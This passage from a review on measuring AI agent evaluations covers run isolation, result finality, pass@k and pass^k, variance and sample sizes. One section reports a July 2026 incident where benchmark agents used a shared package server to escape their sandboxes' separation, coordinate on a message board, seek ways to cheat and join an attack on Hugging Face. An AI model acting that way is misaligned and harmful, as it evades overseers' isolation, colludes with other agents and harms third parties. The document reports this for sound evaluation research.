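| Databases and accounts | An order already placed, a changed password | A separate copy or namespace for each run, or a reset that the evaluator verifies |
| Network between containers | Messages and files | A separate network for each run, or none |
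| Package servers and other common services | Stored files, traces of other runs' activity | A separate instance or namespace for each run |
| Live websites | Posts and edits, plus changes by the site's owners | A saved snapshot of the site |
| The agent's own memory | Notes and earlier solutions | Clearing it before each run |
| The folder used for scoring | Another run's results | A separate folder for each run |

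A namespace is a separately labelled area within a service. Two runs that use different namespaces can share the service without reading or changing each other's entries.

Fresh containers keep one run's file changes from affecting the next. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on Mac computers, starts every task from the same base image and writes the agent's changes to a temporary layer on top. Deleting that layer removes the changes, and a clean machine is ready within 30 seconds.

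Runs are harder to keep independent when they share a database outside the container. In WebArena, a benchmark in which agents work on copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites, all tasks use the same running copies. According to *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), evaluators have to restore these sites before testing the next agent. They also have to run the tasks in an order that stops one from interfering with another, which limits them to two to four tasks at a time. The same software can otherwise run up to 20 tasks in parallel on a laptop and 50–100 on a server, so keeping WebArena's tasks apart makes evaluation much slower.

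Running agents in separate containers doesn't guarantee that their runs are independent. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 ways people deploy public agent benchmarks. The coding harness mini-SWE-agent puts containers on a shared network by default, and three test messages passed from one container to another. Harbor, a different tool, gives each session its own network, and messages didn't get through in the same kind of test. The scoring code for SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, allowed one attempt to overwrite files in another's workspace. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench kept trials of its retail tasks more separate by creating fresh data for each one. These tests show what could pass between runs, but they don't measure how often agents make use of it.

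Evaluators can give each run its own outside services. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risky behaviour by office agents, sends the agents' web, mail and code-repository traffic through controlled services or through projects created for a single run. The agents can still reach the wider internet from their containers, although they are never instructed to.

For tasks that involve the live web, the evaluation framework *UniACE* (2026) can run the agent on saved snapshots instead. The agent then gets the same pages in every run, and nothing it writes can reach the real site. But a snapshot contains only what someone saved, so an agent that takes an unexpected path may find nothing there, much as it would with recorded data.

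*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents with memory, checks isolation because an earlier version had leaked. The agent's container doesn't include the hidden tests or reference solutions, and a run stops with an error if the container isn't available. The network stays on so the agent can reach its model, and the only restriction on other uses is an instruction in the prompt. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, don't count such instructions as a safeguard, because they work only if the system under test obeys them. They also point out that whether an agent found answers during a run is a fact about that run. A benchmark's developers can't certify it in advance, so whoever reports the score has to check.

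### When is the result final?

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build agents, shuts down the agent's container before starting the scoring environment. This prevents the agent from interfering with the scoring and stops any processes still running in the container. But a run may have started work that continues elsewhere, such as a payment that a bank is still processing.

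*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) distinguishes two conditions that evaluators often treat as one matter of cleanup. Outcome finality means that later events can no longer change the result the score is meant to report. Cross-unit separation means that one run can't change another's relevant starting conditions or outcome.

Scoring only final outcomes and keeping runs separate are different conditions, and neither implies the other. Suppose an agent has to transfer money and the bank takes a minute to carry out each transfer. If the evaluator waits a minute before scoring, the outcome is final, but the next run will start with less money if it uses the same account. If each run has its own account, the runs are separate, but an evaluator who scores immediately doesn't know whether the transfer will go through.

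Whether a result is final also depends on what the evaluator claims. "The agent requested the transfer" is settled when the run stops, but "the transfer succeeded" may not be. Casheekar and Tangirala recommend giving a final label only when no later event could change it, and otherwise reporting the result as unresolved.

They demonstrated both problems by replaying fixed tool calls, with no language model involved, against a small service on their own computer. In the finality test, a run asked the service to store a value. The service acknowledged the request at once but applied it after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. With 50 trials at each delay, the results were:

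| When the evaluator scored | Successes | What happened to the 150 delayed writes |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the run stopped | 50 of 200 | Still pending when scored |
| After every write had finished | 200 of 200 | All succeeded |
| After cancelling pending writes and confirming the cancellation | 50 of 200 | None took place |

Scoring immediately and cancelling unfinished writes before scoring both give 150 failures. A confirmed cancellation makes those failures final because the writes will never happen. Without it, the writes were only late, and an evaluator who waited would have recorded all 150 as successes. In a control test where the service finished each write before replying, the time of scoring made no difference in 600 trials.

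The separation test used pairs of runs. Run A requested a delayed write. Run B then began with a fresh task, set the service to the value it needed, and passed if that value was still there at scoring. When both runs used the same entry in the service, A's write changed B's result in 150 of 200 pairs. This never happened when each run had its own namespace, when A requested no write, or when B ran before A.

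Run B in effect reset the service by setting its own value at the start. That worked when run A's write had already finished, but in the other 150 pairs A's write arrived later and overwrote B's value. Casheekar and Tangirala's verified reset waits until A's write can no longer take effect, then restores the value and checks it before B begins. It prevented the problem in all 200 pairs.

These counts follow from the design. A quarter of the writes had no delay, so a quarter of the trials came out right. Without the zero delay in the schedule, all of the remaining 150 would have come out wrong. Casheekar and Tangirala say that the numbers don't estimate how common either problem is. But the experiment shows that scoring at a different time or sharing a service can change scores even when the agent's actions stay exactly the same.

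To find out whether readers of real benchmarks could detect such problems, they reviewed the public documentation of ten:

| What the documentation covers | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting state, or keeping it on purpose | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Work still unfinished when the run stops | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Evidence for counting runs separately | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

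RE-Bench is one of the six that don't report how they treat unfinished work. Its agents do machine-learning research and can start long computations in the background, but its documents don't state what happens to these when the time runs out. The question doesn't arise for τ-bench or another benchmark, ToolSandbox, because their tools finish each change before returning control to the agent.

The review is limited because Casheekar and Tangirala chose its ten benchmarks deliberately and only one reviewer coded them. A benchmark may also be run better or worse than its documents suggest, since the network and containers depend on who runs it.

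A trajectory doesn't help much here, because it may record only that the agent requested something. Casheekar and Tangirala propose a second log, the open-effects record, of everything that could still matter after the run stops. For each unfinished job, account or shared file, the log would list its current status, the system that controls it and the other runs that could encounter it. The log can miss things, so an empty one doesn't prove that nothing is left over. A simple extra check, borrowed from software testing, is to change the order of the tests. If a result changes too, that can reveal that the tests share something.

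### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark, ExploitGym, with tens of thousands of agents, and agents in runs it had meant to keep separate began communicating with each other. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, but they all got software packages from the same internal server, and some discovered that they could use it to communicate. Around 1,200 agents came to share a message board there, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

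The board affected what agents did in their own runs. Agents with identical tasks formed teams, and some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that would give the others information. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 agents that METR sampled had received work that traced back to it. OpenAI started more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of these also joined the board, so starting later didn't keep a run separate. METR's figures are approximate because the investigators had six days on site and relied on AI tools to read most of the transcripts.

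The 1,200 agents don't count as 1,200 independent samples, because hundreds of them turned to the attack after others had posted a promising discovery on the board. So although 700 of them (58%) joined, we can't conclude that an agent in this situation has a 58% chance of joining an attack. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined.

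The 1,200 runs count as a single sample for estimating how often a connected group of agents ends up attacking someone. They offer little evidence about how often an isolated agent would do so, because these agents weren't isolated. Each agent's behaviour before it discovered the board is closer to independent evidence, but only about what agents do early in a run.

The 1,200 connected runs also affect the benchmark score, and discarding them would bias it because they weren't a random selection. The agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually ones whose tasks had turned out to be impossible, so discarding the connected runs would remove many impossible tasks and raise the average. It would be better to remove every impossible task, whether or not its agent found the board, and then deal with the remaining connected runs separately.

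Besides OpenAI's case, Casheekar and Tangirala cite a report by the UK AI Security Institute in which later runs found and used material that an earlier run had left behind. They note that such incidents don't show how often runs become linked elsewhere.

### How to count connected runs

An evaluator who can't rule out a link between runs can either treat the connected runs as one unit or model the link. If the evaluator in the coding example did ten runs on each of 20 machines without cleaning up between runs, the 200 runs would form only 20 separate groups, and any standard error should account for that grouping.

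Grouping corrects the number of independent observations, but it doesn't correct the average. The mean across the 20 machines is still about 90%. That is the right figure for the agent's performance over ten attempts on a machine that nobody resets, but it's far too high for an agent that starts fresh. Likewise, in the replay experiment, grouping turned 400 runs into 200 pairs but left the 150 altered results in place. To estimate the fresh-start rate, the evaluator could use only the first run on each machine, which gives 20 independent runs with an expected success rate of 50%.

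Modelling the link between runs uses more of the data. The evaluator records whether each run found an existing solution and estimates the success rate separately for runs that did and runs that didn't. On average, about two runs per machine start without a solution, so the 20 machines provide about 40 useful runs instead of 20. But this assumes that failed runs leave nothing behind that affects later runs. If a failed run leaves half-finished code, the next one doesn't start from scratch, and the model would have to account for that too.

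Dependence between runs distorts measures of reliability even more than it distorts averages. τ-bench reports pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. For ten independent attempts with a 50% success rate, pass^k is about 0.1%. If nobody resets the machine between attempts, it is 50%, because every later attempt succeeds if the first one does.

### When the whole sequence is the unit

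Evaluators who are measuring whether an agent learns from experience want one task to influence the next, so the unit to count is the whole sequence of tasks. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of learning with simulated household chores. The agent first does two basic tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, and then a related advanced task that combines more actions. The benchmark has 168 basic and 100 advanced tasks.

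Huang and colleagues tested two language models in four harnesses each. Without any practice, these eight agents completed 3–12% of the advanced tasks, or 8% on average. The average rose to 35% when the agents kept the full record of the two basic tasks, and to 30% when they kept only a summary they had written themselves. The gain from the full record varied a lot between agents, with one improving only from 11% to 16% and another from 11% to 52%.

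Each of these scores comes from 100 sequences of three tasks, which shouldn't be counted as 300 independent runs because the result on the advanced task depends on what the agent did in the two basic ones. The benchmark is meant to measure that dependence. The 100 sequences need 200 basic tasks and only 168 are available, so some sequences must practise on the same task. A shared task is a common feature of those sequences, like a shared model, as long as the agent starts each sequence with no memory of the others. The environment can't carry anything over from one sequence to the next, because Huang and colleagues replaced the live simulator with a fixed map of states, in which the same action in the same state always leads to the same next image.

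Evaluators of learning agents still have to decide what may persist. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies whether an agent's habit of agreeing with its user survives in the files it saves. The agent may write files during a first chat of five turns. The evaluator then clears everything except those files and asks three follow-up questions. The files never pass to another run. *AgentCanary* (2026) applies the same rule to security tests that span several sessions, so that it can detect, for example, harmful instructions that take effect only later.

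*One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) tests agents that adapt as they work through a long series of tasks. One series has 108 tasks on WebArena's sites. It has three rounds, and the evaluators restore the websites before each round so that changes from one round don't affect the next. Within a round, changes made during one task can still affect later tasks. Every agent gets the tasks in the same shuffled order, which makes comparisons between agents fairer, but with only one order the evaluators can't tell how much the results depend on it.

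Counting sequences instead of answers can make a sample much smaller. In one experiment in *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model attempt the 30 problems of the AIME 26 mathematics competition, keeping its memory from one problem to the next. They ran the full set four times in each of three harnesses, which gave 120 answers per harness but only four independent sequences. They also turned off automatic retries, because a failed attempt might already have changed the memory that the retry would use. Keeping memory helped the model in one harness and hurt it in the other two.

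With four sequences each, such differences could be partly luck. But the same pattern appeared when Zhou and colleagues gave the model a fixed memory from the previous year's competition, which it couldn't add to. A fixed memory can't carry anything from one attempt to the next, so it is a shared feature like the model itself, and the attempts can count separately again. They all still depend on what that one memory contained, and measuring how much that matters would require building several such memories.

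## How many runs are needed, and what should be computed from them?

The answer depends on what the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. An evaluator can give the same agent the same task again or add more tasks. A developer can also retrain the agent from scratch. Training involves chance, so the same procedure can produce a good agent one time and a poor one the next.

More attempts, tasks or training runs can't make up for a lack of one of the others. A thousand attempts at one task give a precise success rate for that task but little information about other tasks. Similarly, testing one trained agent on a thousand tasks doesn't measure how well its training method would work a second time. Someone choosing between two finished agents needs only enough tasks and attempts, but a researcher who claims to have found a better training method also needs several training runs.

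### The uncertainty of a success rate

Suppose an agent attempts each of $M$ tasks $N$ times, and every attempt either succeeds or fails. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates two sources of uncertainty in the average success rate. The first is chance within a task. If the agent's true success probability on task $i$ is $\rho_i$, its observed success rate over $N$ independent attempts has mean $\rho_i$ and variance $\rho_i(1-\rho_i)/N$. The second is the choice of tasks. Some tasks are harder for the agent than others, so $\rho_i$ varies across tasks with variance $\tau^2$.

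If the tasks are independent draws from a larger population, the two variances add up. The observed rate on a randomly drawn task then has variance $\tau^2 + \mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]/N$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the population of tasks. Averaging $M$ such rates divides the variance by $M$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2 + \mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]/N}{M}.$$

The standard error is the square root of this, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the mean. Take 100 tasks with $\tau^2 = 0.10$ and $\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)] = 0.15$, which describes an agent that succeeds half the time on average:

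| Attempts per task | Total runs | Standard error for new tasks of the same kind | Standard error for these 100 tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Unlimited | – | 0.032 | 0 |

The third column never falls below $\sqrt{\tau^2/M} = 0.032$. This floor remains even if every $\rho_i$ is known exactly, because a different 100 tasks would have been a little easier or harder. It disappears if the evaluator cares only about the fixed benchmark, since $\tau^2$ then drops out of the formula. This is the case for a company whose agent does the same 100 jobs every night. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions. Most readers of a benchmark score want to know about tasks outside the benchmark, so the floor applies to them.

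For a fixed number of runs, adding tasks reduces the standard error more than repeating them. In the example, one attempt at each of 500 tasks would give a standard error of 0.022, compared with 0.036 for five attempts at each of 100 tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, therefore advise using every available task before repeating any. But writing a new task can cost far more than rerunning an old one, and with a single attempt per task an evaluator can't separate the variance between tasks from the variance between attempts at the same task. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that repetition can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

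Treating 500 attempts at 100 tasks as 500 independent observations gives the wrong standard error. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent on 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. The mean was 0.48 either way, but the standard error was 0.073 when they grouped the attempts by task and 0.025 when they pooled all 400. The pooled figure is also wrong for a fixed benchmark, where the standard error should be 0.020 because differences between tasks add no uncertainty when the tasks stay the same. Mustahsan and colleagues give the pooled formula for confidence intervals, although later in the same paper they warn against pooling.

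Tasks can also be related to one another, like several jobs on one website or several bugs in one program. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles such groups with clustered standard errors. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on task $i$ of group $c$, and $\bar s$ is the mean over all $M$ tasks, then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

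Adding up the deviations within each group before squaring them makes the standard error larger when tasks in a group succeed and fail together. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error computed this way was three times as large as the ordinary one.

### One success, any success or every success

Averages hide an important difference between agents. Suppose there are two tasks. One agent always solves the first and never the second, while another solves each of them half the time:

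| | Always solves one of the two | Solves each half the time |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 (one attempt succeeds) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pass@5 (at least one of five succeeds) | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| pass^5 (all five succeed) | 0.5 | 0.03 |

For a single task, pass@k is $1-(1-\rho)^k$ and pass^k is $\rho^k$. The benchmark's value for either metric is the average over its tasks. Raising the overall success rate of 0.5 to the fifth power would give 0.03 for both agents, which is wrong for the agent that always solves the same task.

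Pass@k is a sensible measure when something, such as a set of software tests, can pick out the successful attempt and failed attempts do no harm. In the earlier laptop example, a second attempt doesn't help if the first one deleted the photos. For customer service, pass^k is the more natural measure, because every customer needs the agent to get it right. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for that setting. GPT-4o, then among the best language models, solved fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Success on every attempt is only one part of reliability, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) extends to robustness, predictability and safety.

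Nobody knows $\rho$, so an evaluator has to estimate both measures from the number of successes $c$ in $N$ recorded attempts, with $N$ at least as large as $k$:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass\textasciicircum}k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The binomial coefficient $\binom{N}{k}$ counts the ways to choose $k$ of the $N$ attempts. The estimate of pass@k is the share of those choices that include at least one success, and the estimate of pass^k is the share that contain only successes. Both estimates are right on average for any $N \ge k$.

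Substituting the observed rate $c/N$ for $\rho$ gives biased estimates, which on average make an agent look more consistent than it is and make retrying look less useful. If an agent solves a task half the time and an evaluator records ten attempts, the estimate averages 0.067 for pass^5, whose true value is 0.031, and 0.933 for pass@5, whose true value is 0.969. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the unbiased estimator of pass@k, also shows that this substitution underestimates pass@k.

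Unbiased estimates can still be very noisy. Milletarì and Kundu's exact variance formula gives the estimate of pass^5 in this example a standard error of 0.074, more than twice the value being estimated. The estimate becomes useful only when averaged over many tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu show what the measures add by comparing one language model before and after further training by reinforcement learning. The tasks came from Thinkingbox, a benchmark with about 100 business tasks in each of five areas. The trained model's pass@1 was higher in every area, by 4 to 15 percentage points. But the 95% intervals for the overall differences in pass@5 and pass@20 included zero, while the estimates of pass^k improved more noticeably. Most likely, training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

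### How much scores vary in practice

Bjarnason and colleagues, who described the two diverging runs on the Django task, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests. They combined three language models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations through all 500 tasks ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories. Each combination's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst rounds, where a round is one pass through the 500 tasks. Many papers report a single round, so a claimed improvement of 2 or 3 points may be luck.

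The variation persisted at temperature 0. For the model Qwen3-32B in the simpler harness, the standard deviation between rounds rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at its normal temperature and 56 at temperature 0.

Lowering the temperature also changes the agent. DeepSWE-preview solved 31% of the tasks at its normal temperature and 20% at temperature 0. Miller advises against lowering it just to reduce noise, partly because this can increase the variance between questions, which repeated attempts can't reduce. Suppose a model's success probabilities on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so each success probability becomes 0 or 1. That removes the chance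 variation within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4.

The published figures are enough to roughly separate the two sources of variance. In the more elaborate harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds. All the rounds used the same tasks, so this spread reflects only chance within tasks and implies that $\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]$ is about $500 \times 0.015^2 \approx 0.11$. The two variances add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean success rate. That total is 0.23 here, so $\tau^2$ is also about 0.11. Ten rounds therefore give a standard error of about 0.5 points for the success rate on these 500 tasks, but 1.6 points for the success rate on new tasks of the same kind. This agent's pass@5 was 53% and its pass^5 was 16%.

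The share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks is the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}.$$

The ICC is about 0.5 for DeepSWE-preview in that harness. In the two-task example, it is 1 for the agent that always solves the same task and 0 for the agent that solves each task half the time. Mustahsan and colleagues had two agents answer questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, 64 times each. The ICC ranged from 0.30, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, to 0.77, for GPT-5 on easier ones.

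Their conclusion that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also improves is too strict. An agent that solves every task 95% of the time has an ICC of 0, because no task is harder for it than any other. If it replaced the agent that always solves one of two tasks and never solves the other, the success rate would rise from 50% to 95% while the ICC fell from 1 to 0. The ICC depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent, and pass^k measures consistency more directly.

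Researchers can also use the ICC to measure how well a single run distinguishes one version of an agent from another. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* with coding agents that had to find and operate specialised scientific models, for example to estimate from images how far away galaxies are. They varied the information the agent received, its time limit, its language model, how it reasoned and how firmly it was prompted to check its work. The full release contains 18,240 trajectories, of which 8,640 come from the main experiments, where 432 configurations each attempted four tasks five times.

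In 42% of the combinations of configuration and task, the agent finished within its time limit in some of the five runs but not in others. The share ranged from 18% to 72% across tasks. A single run is therefore often misleading about whether a configuration can finish. Mixed results don't imply a finishing rate near 50%, since a configuration that finishes 90% of the time will also produce a mixed set of five runs about 41% of the time.

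Scores varied too. Wiedmann and colleagues first set aside runs that scored little or no better than a trivial answer. Differences between configurations then explained 46% of the variance in scores, and the other 54% came from repeating the same configuration. With $n$ runs per configuration, the share of the variance in the average scores that reflects real differences rises to

$$R_n = \frac{n\,\mathrm{ICC}}{1+(n-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}.$$

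Setting $R_n$ to 0.8, a common standard for a reliable measurement, gives $n = 4.7$, so they recommend about five runs. Including the near-trivial runs raises $n$ to 6.2.

Five is an average over tasks, though. Among serious attempts, the number of runs needed ranged from about 4 for classifying DNA sequences to 54 for a set of astronomy questions. Almost every configuration used the same weak specialist model on the astronomy questions, so there was little real difference to detect. Even where five runs are enough to tell configurations apart, each configuration's score may still be uncertain. On the galaxy task, the 95% interval for a single configuration's score had an average half-width equal to 92% of the gap between a trivial answer's score and the specialist model's.

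### Comparing two agents

When two agents attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can subtract one agent's score from the other's on each task and then average the differences. Hard tasks lower both scores, so much of the variation between tasks cancels out. Let $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ be each agent's value of $\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]$. In Miller's analysis, the variance of the average difference is

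$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p_A - \bar p_B) = \frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/N}{M}, \qquad \omega^2 = \tau_A^2 + \tau_B^2 - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\rho_A, \rho_B).$$

The covariance is large if the same tasks are hard for both agents. An unpaired comparison has no covariance term, so $\omega^2$ is $\tau_A^2 + \tau_B^2$.

A power calculation turns this into the number of runs needed. The usual aim is to detect a true difference 80% of the time while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is none. For that, the true difference has to be at least $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors. Suppose both agents resemble the one in the first example ($\tau^2 = 0.10$, $\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)] = 0.15$, 100 tasks) and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. The smallest difference an evaluator could reliably detect is then:

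| Attempts per task by each agent | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 16 points |
| 5 | 14 points | 9 points |
| 20 | 13 points | 7 points |

Pairing and repetition work best together, because pairing reduces variation between tasks and repetition reduces variation within them. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 870 tasks with five attempts each, or about 2,970 tasks with one attempt each. The single-attempt design needs fewer total runs but more than three times as many tasks.

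Wang found a similar pattern in real data. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison with one attempt per problem. Either pairing or averaging over several attempts reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to 2–4 points. A power calculation would give higher thresholds, because when the true difference equals one of these thresholds, the observed difference falls below it half the time.

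Wang also derives a rule of thumb from more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons with one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference is often close to $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/M}$. For agents that solve about half of SWE-bench Verified, this is 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about 4.4 points between two single rounds is not significant. Readers can apply the rule to published scores without the results for each task.

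An evaluator who does have those results for a single round can use McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend. It ignores the tasks on which the agents agree. If $n_{10}$ is the number of tasks that only agent A solved and $n_{01}$ the number that only agent B solved, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_{01} - n_{10}| - 1)^2}{n_{01} + n_{10}},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose A solves 15 more of 500 tasks than B, a lead of 3 points. If A alone solved 40 tasks and B alone solved 25, the statistic is 3.0 and the lead could be chance. If the numbers were 30 and 15, it would be 4.4, so the same lead of 3 points would be significant.

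Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many rounds of SWE-bench Verified each agent needs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 rounds per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. That standard deviation covers only chance variation on the same 500 tasks, so 36 rounds could establish that one agent is a point better on this benchmark but not that it would be better on other bugs. If both agents have a $\tau^2$ of 0.11 and their success probabilities have a very high correlation of 0.9, then even with unlimited rounds, 500 tasks can reliably reveal an advantage on new tasks only if it is at least about 1.9 points.

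Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models on new questions takes 969 questions if each model's score doesn't vary between answers to the same question and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. With 198 questions and substantial variation between answers, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6 points.

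### Training runs in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers encountered these problems earlier, in experiments where each repetition meant training an agent again, which takes more computation than running a trained one again. A random seed is the number that sets a program's random choices, including the network's initial state and the actions the agent tries while learning. In 2017, Henderson, Islam and colleagues reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that they had trained a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. A standard test found a significant difference between the two averages ($p = 0.0016$), although the groups differed only by chance.

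Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the published result is for only one of them, so it shows what can happen but not how often. It was still a serious warning because, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as had their own paper. Some researchers also reported only their best few training runs.

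A trained agent's scores also vary from one attempt to the next. *Let's Play Again* (2019) examined this variation in individual trained agents that play Atari video games, and describes itself as the first known study to do so. Running one trained agent many times measures this variation precisely, but not the variation between training runs.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how many training runs a comparison needs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with only two to three hours of play per game, and scored every trained agent by its average return over 100 episodes. They then drew small sets of these runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs and reported the median score across games. Medians from such small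 sets varied so much that a reliable figure would have taken 50 to 100 runs, far more than most research groups could run.

Medians from few training runs were also biased. The expected median score of the algorithm SPR differed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 training runs, on a scale where 1 matches an average human player. For comparison, SPR led one rival by 0.08 on average. Some papers had reported an agent's best score during training instead of its score at the end. Scoring DER, an older algorithm, the same way put it well above CURL, a newer method that had seemed to beat it.

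Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead of the median. To compute it, the evaluator puts the scores from all games and training runs in one list, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. One game with an enormous score can dominate an ordinary mean, while almost half the games could score zero without changing the median. The interquartile mean avoids both problems and has much narrower confidence intervals than the median.

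The interquartile mean is unsuitable for success rates and counts of harm, which need the ordinary mean. If each score is 1 for success or 0 for failure, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has an interquartile mean of 1, because all of its failures are in the lowest quarter of scores, which the calculation leaves out. It leaves out rare disasters for the same reason.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the stratified bootstrap for confidence intervals. For each game, a program draws as many scores as there were training runs, at random and with repeats allowed, then computes the interquartile mean of the scores drawn across all games. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because the games stay fixed, the interval reflects uncertainty about new training runs on the same games, not about performance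 on other games. With only three training runs per game, it tends to be too narrow. The paper also suggests plotting performance profiles, which show the share of scores above each level, so that readers can see the weak results as well as the average.

Recent advice for language-model agents is similar. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times, doing a power calculation in advance, and reporting pass@k and pass^k alongside pass@1. Wiedmann and colleagues also recommend reporting the share of runs that finish. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for paired and clustered comparisons, and states that every method in it is decades old.

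The advice differs on significance tests. Agarwal and colleagues advise against them because readers tend to take a non-significant result as proof of no difference, and because with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. Miller uses them to plan how many tasks or runs to collect, as do Bjarnason and colleagues. An evaluator can follow both recommendations by choosing the sample size with a power calculation, then publishing the size of the difference with its confidence interval.

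### When no run goes wrong

The usual standard error fails when an evaluator looks for rare harm and finds none. With zero violations in $n$ runs, the estimated rate and its estimated standard error are both 0, which would suggest perfect certainty. Milletarì and Kundu point out that an observed rate of 0 doesn't establish that the true rate is 0.

A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean record surprising. If each run has a probability $p$ of a violation and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The upper end of a 95% confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

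$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

At 95% confidence, 300 runs without harm rule out only harm rates above about 1%. An agent that causes harm in one run out of 200 would have a 22% chance of passing this test, and if people used it 10,000 times a day, it would cause harm about 50 times a day. Ruling out rates above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without harm, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes about 3 million. A single harmful run in 300 raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

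Suppose the 300 clean runs are three attempts at each of 100 tasks. The 1% bound on the average rate holds for those 100 tasks. But harm may depend almost entirely on the task. For example, an agent might always delete the wrong folder if its name looks like a backup, and never otherwise. Repeating a task then adds no information about other tasks, so the runs count as only 100 observations and exclude only rates above about 3% for new tasks. Evaluators should therefore use as many different tasks as possible, especially when looking for rare harm rather than measuring success.

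Comparing two agents on rare harm takes even more runs. If one agent causes harm in 1% of runs and another in 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 4,700 independent runs of each to detect the difference 80% of the time. With 300 runs of each, the expected numbers of harmful runs are 3 and 1.5, and the more dangerous agent will quite often show fewer harmful runs than the safer one.

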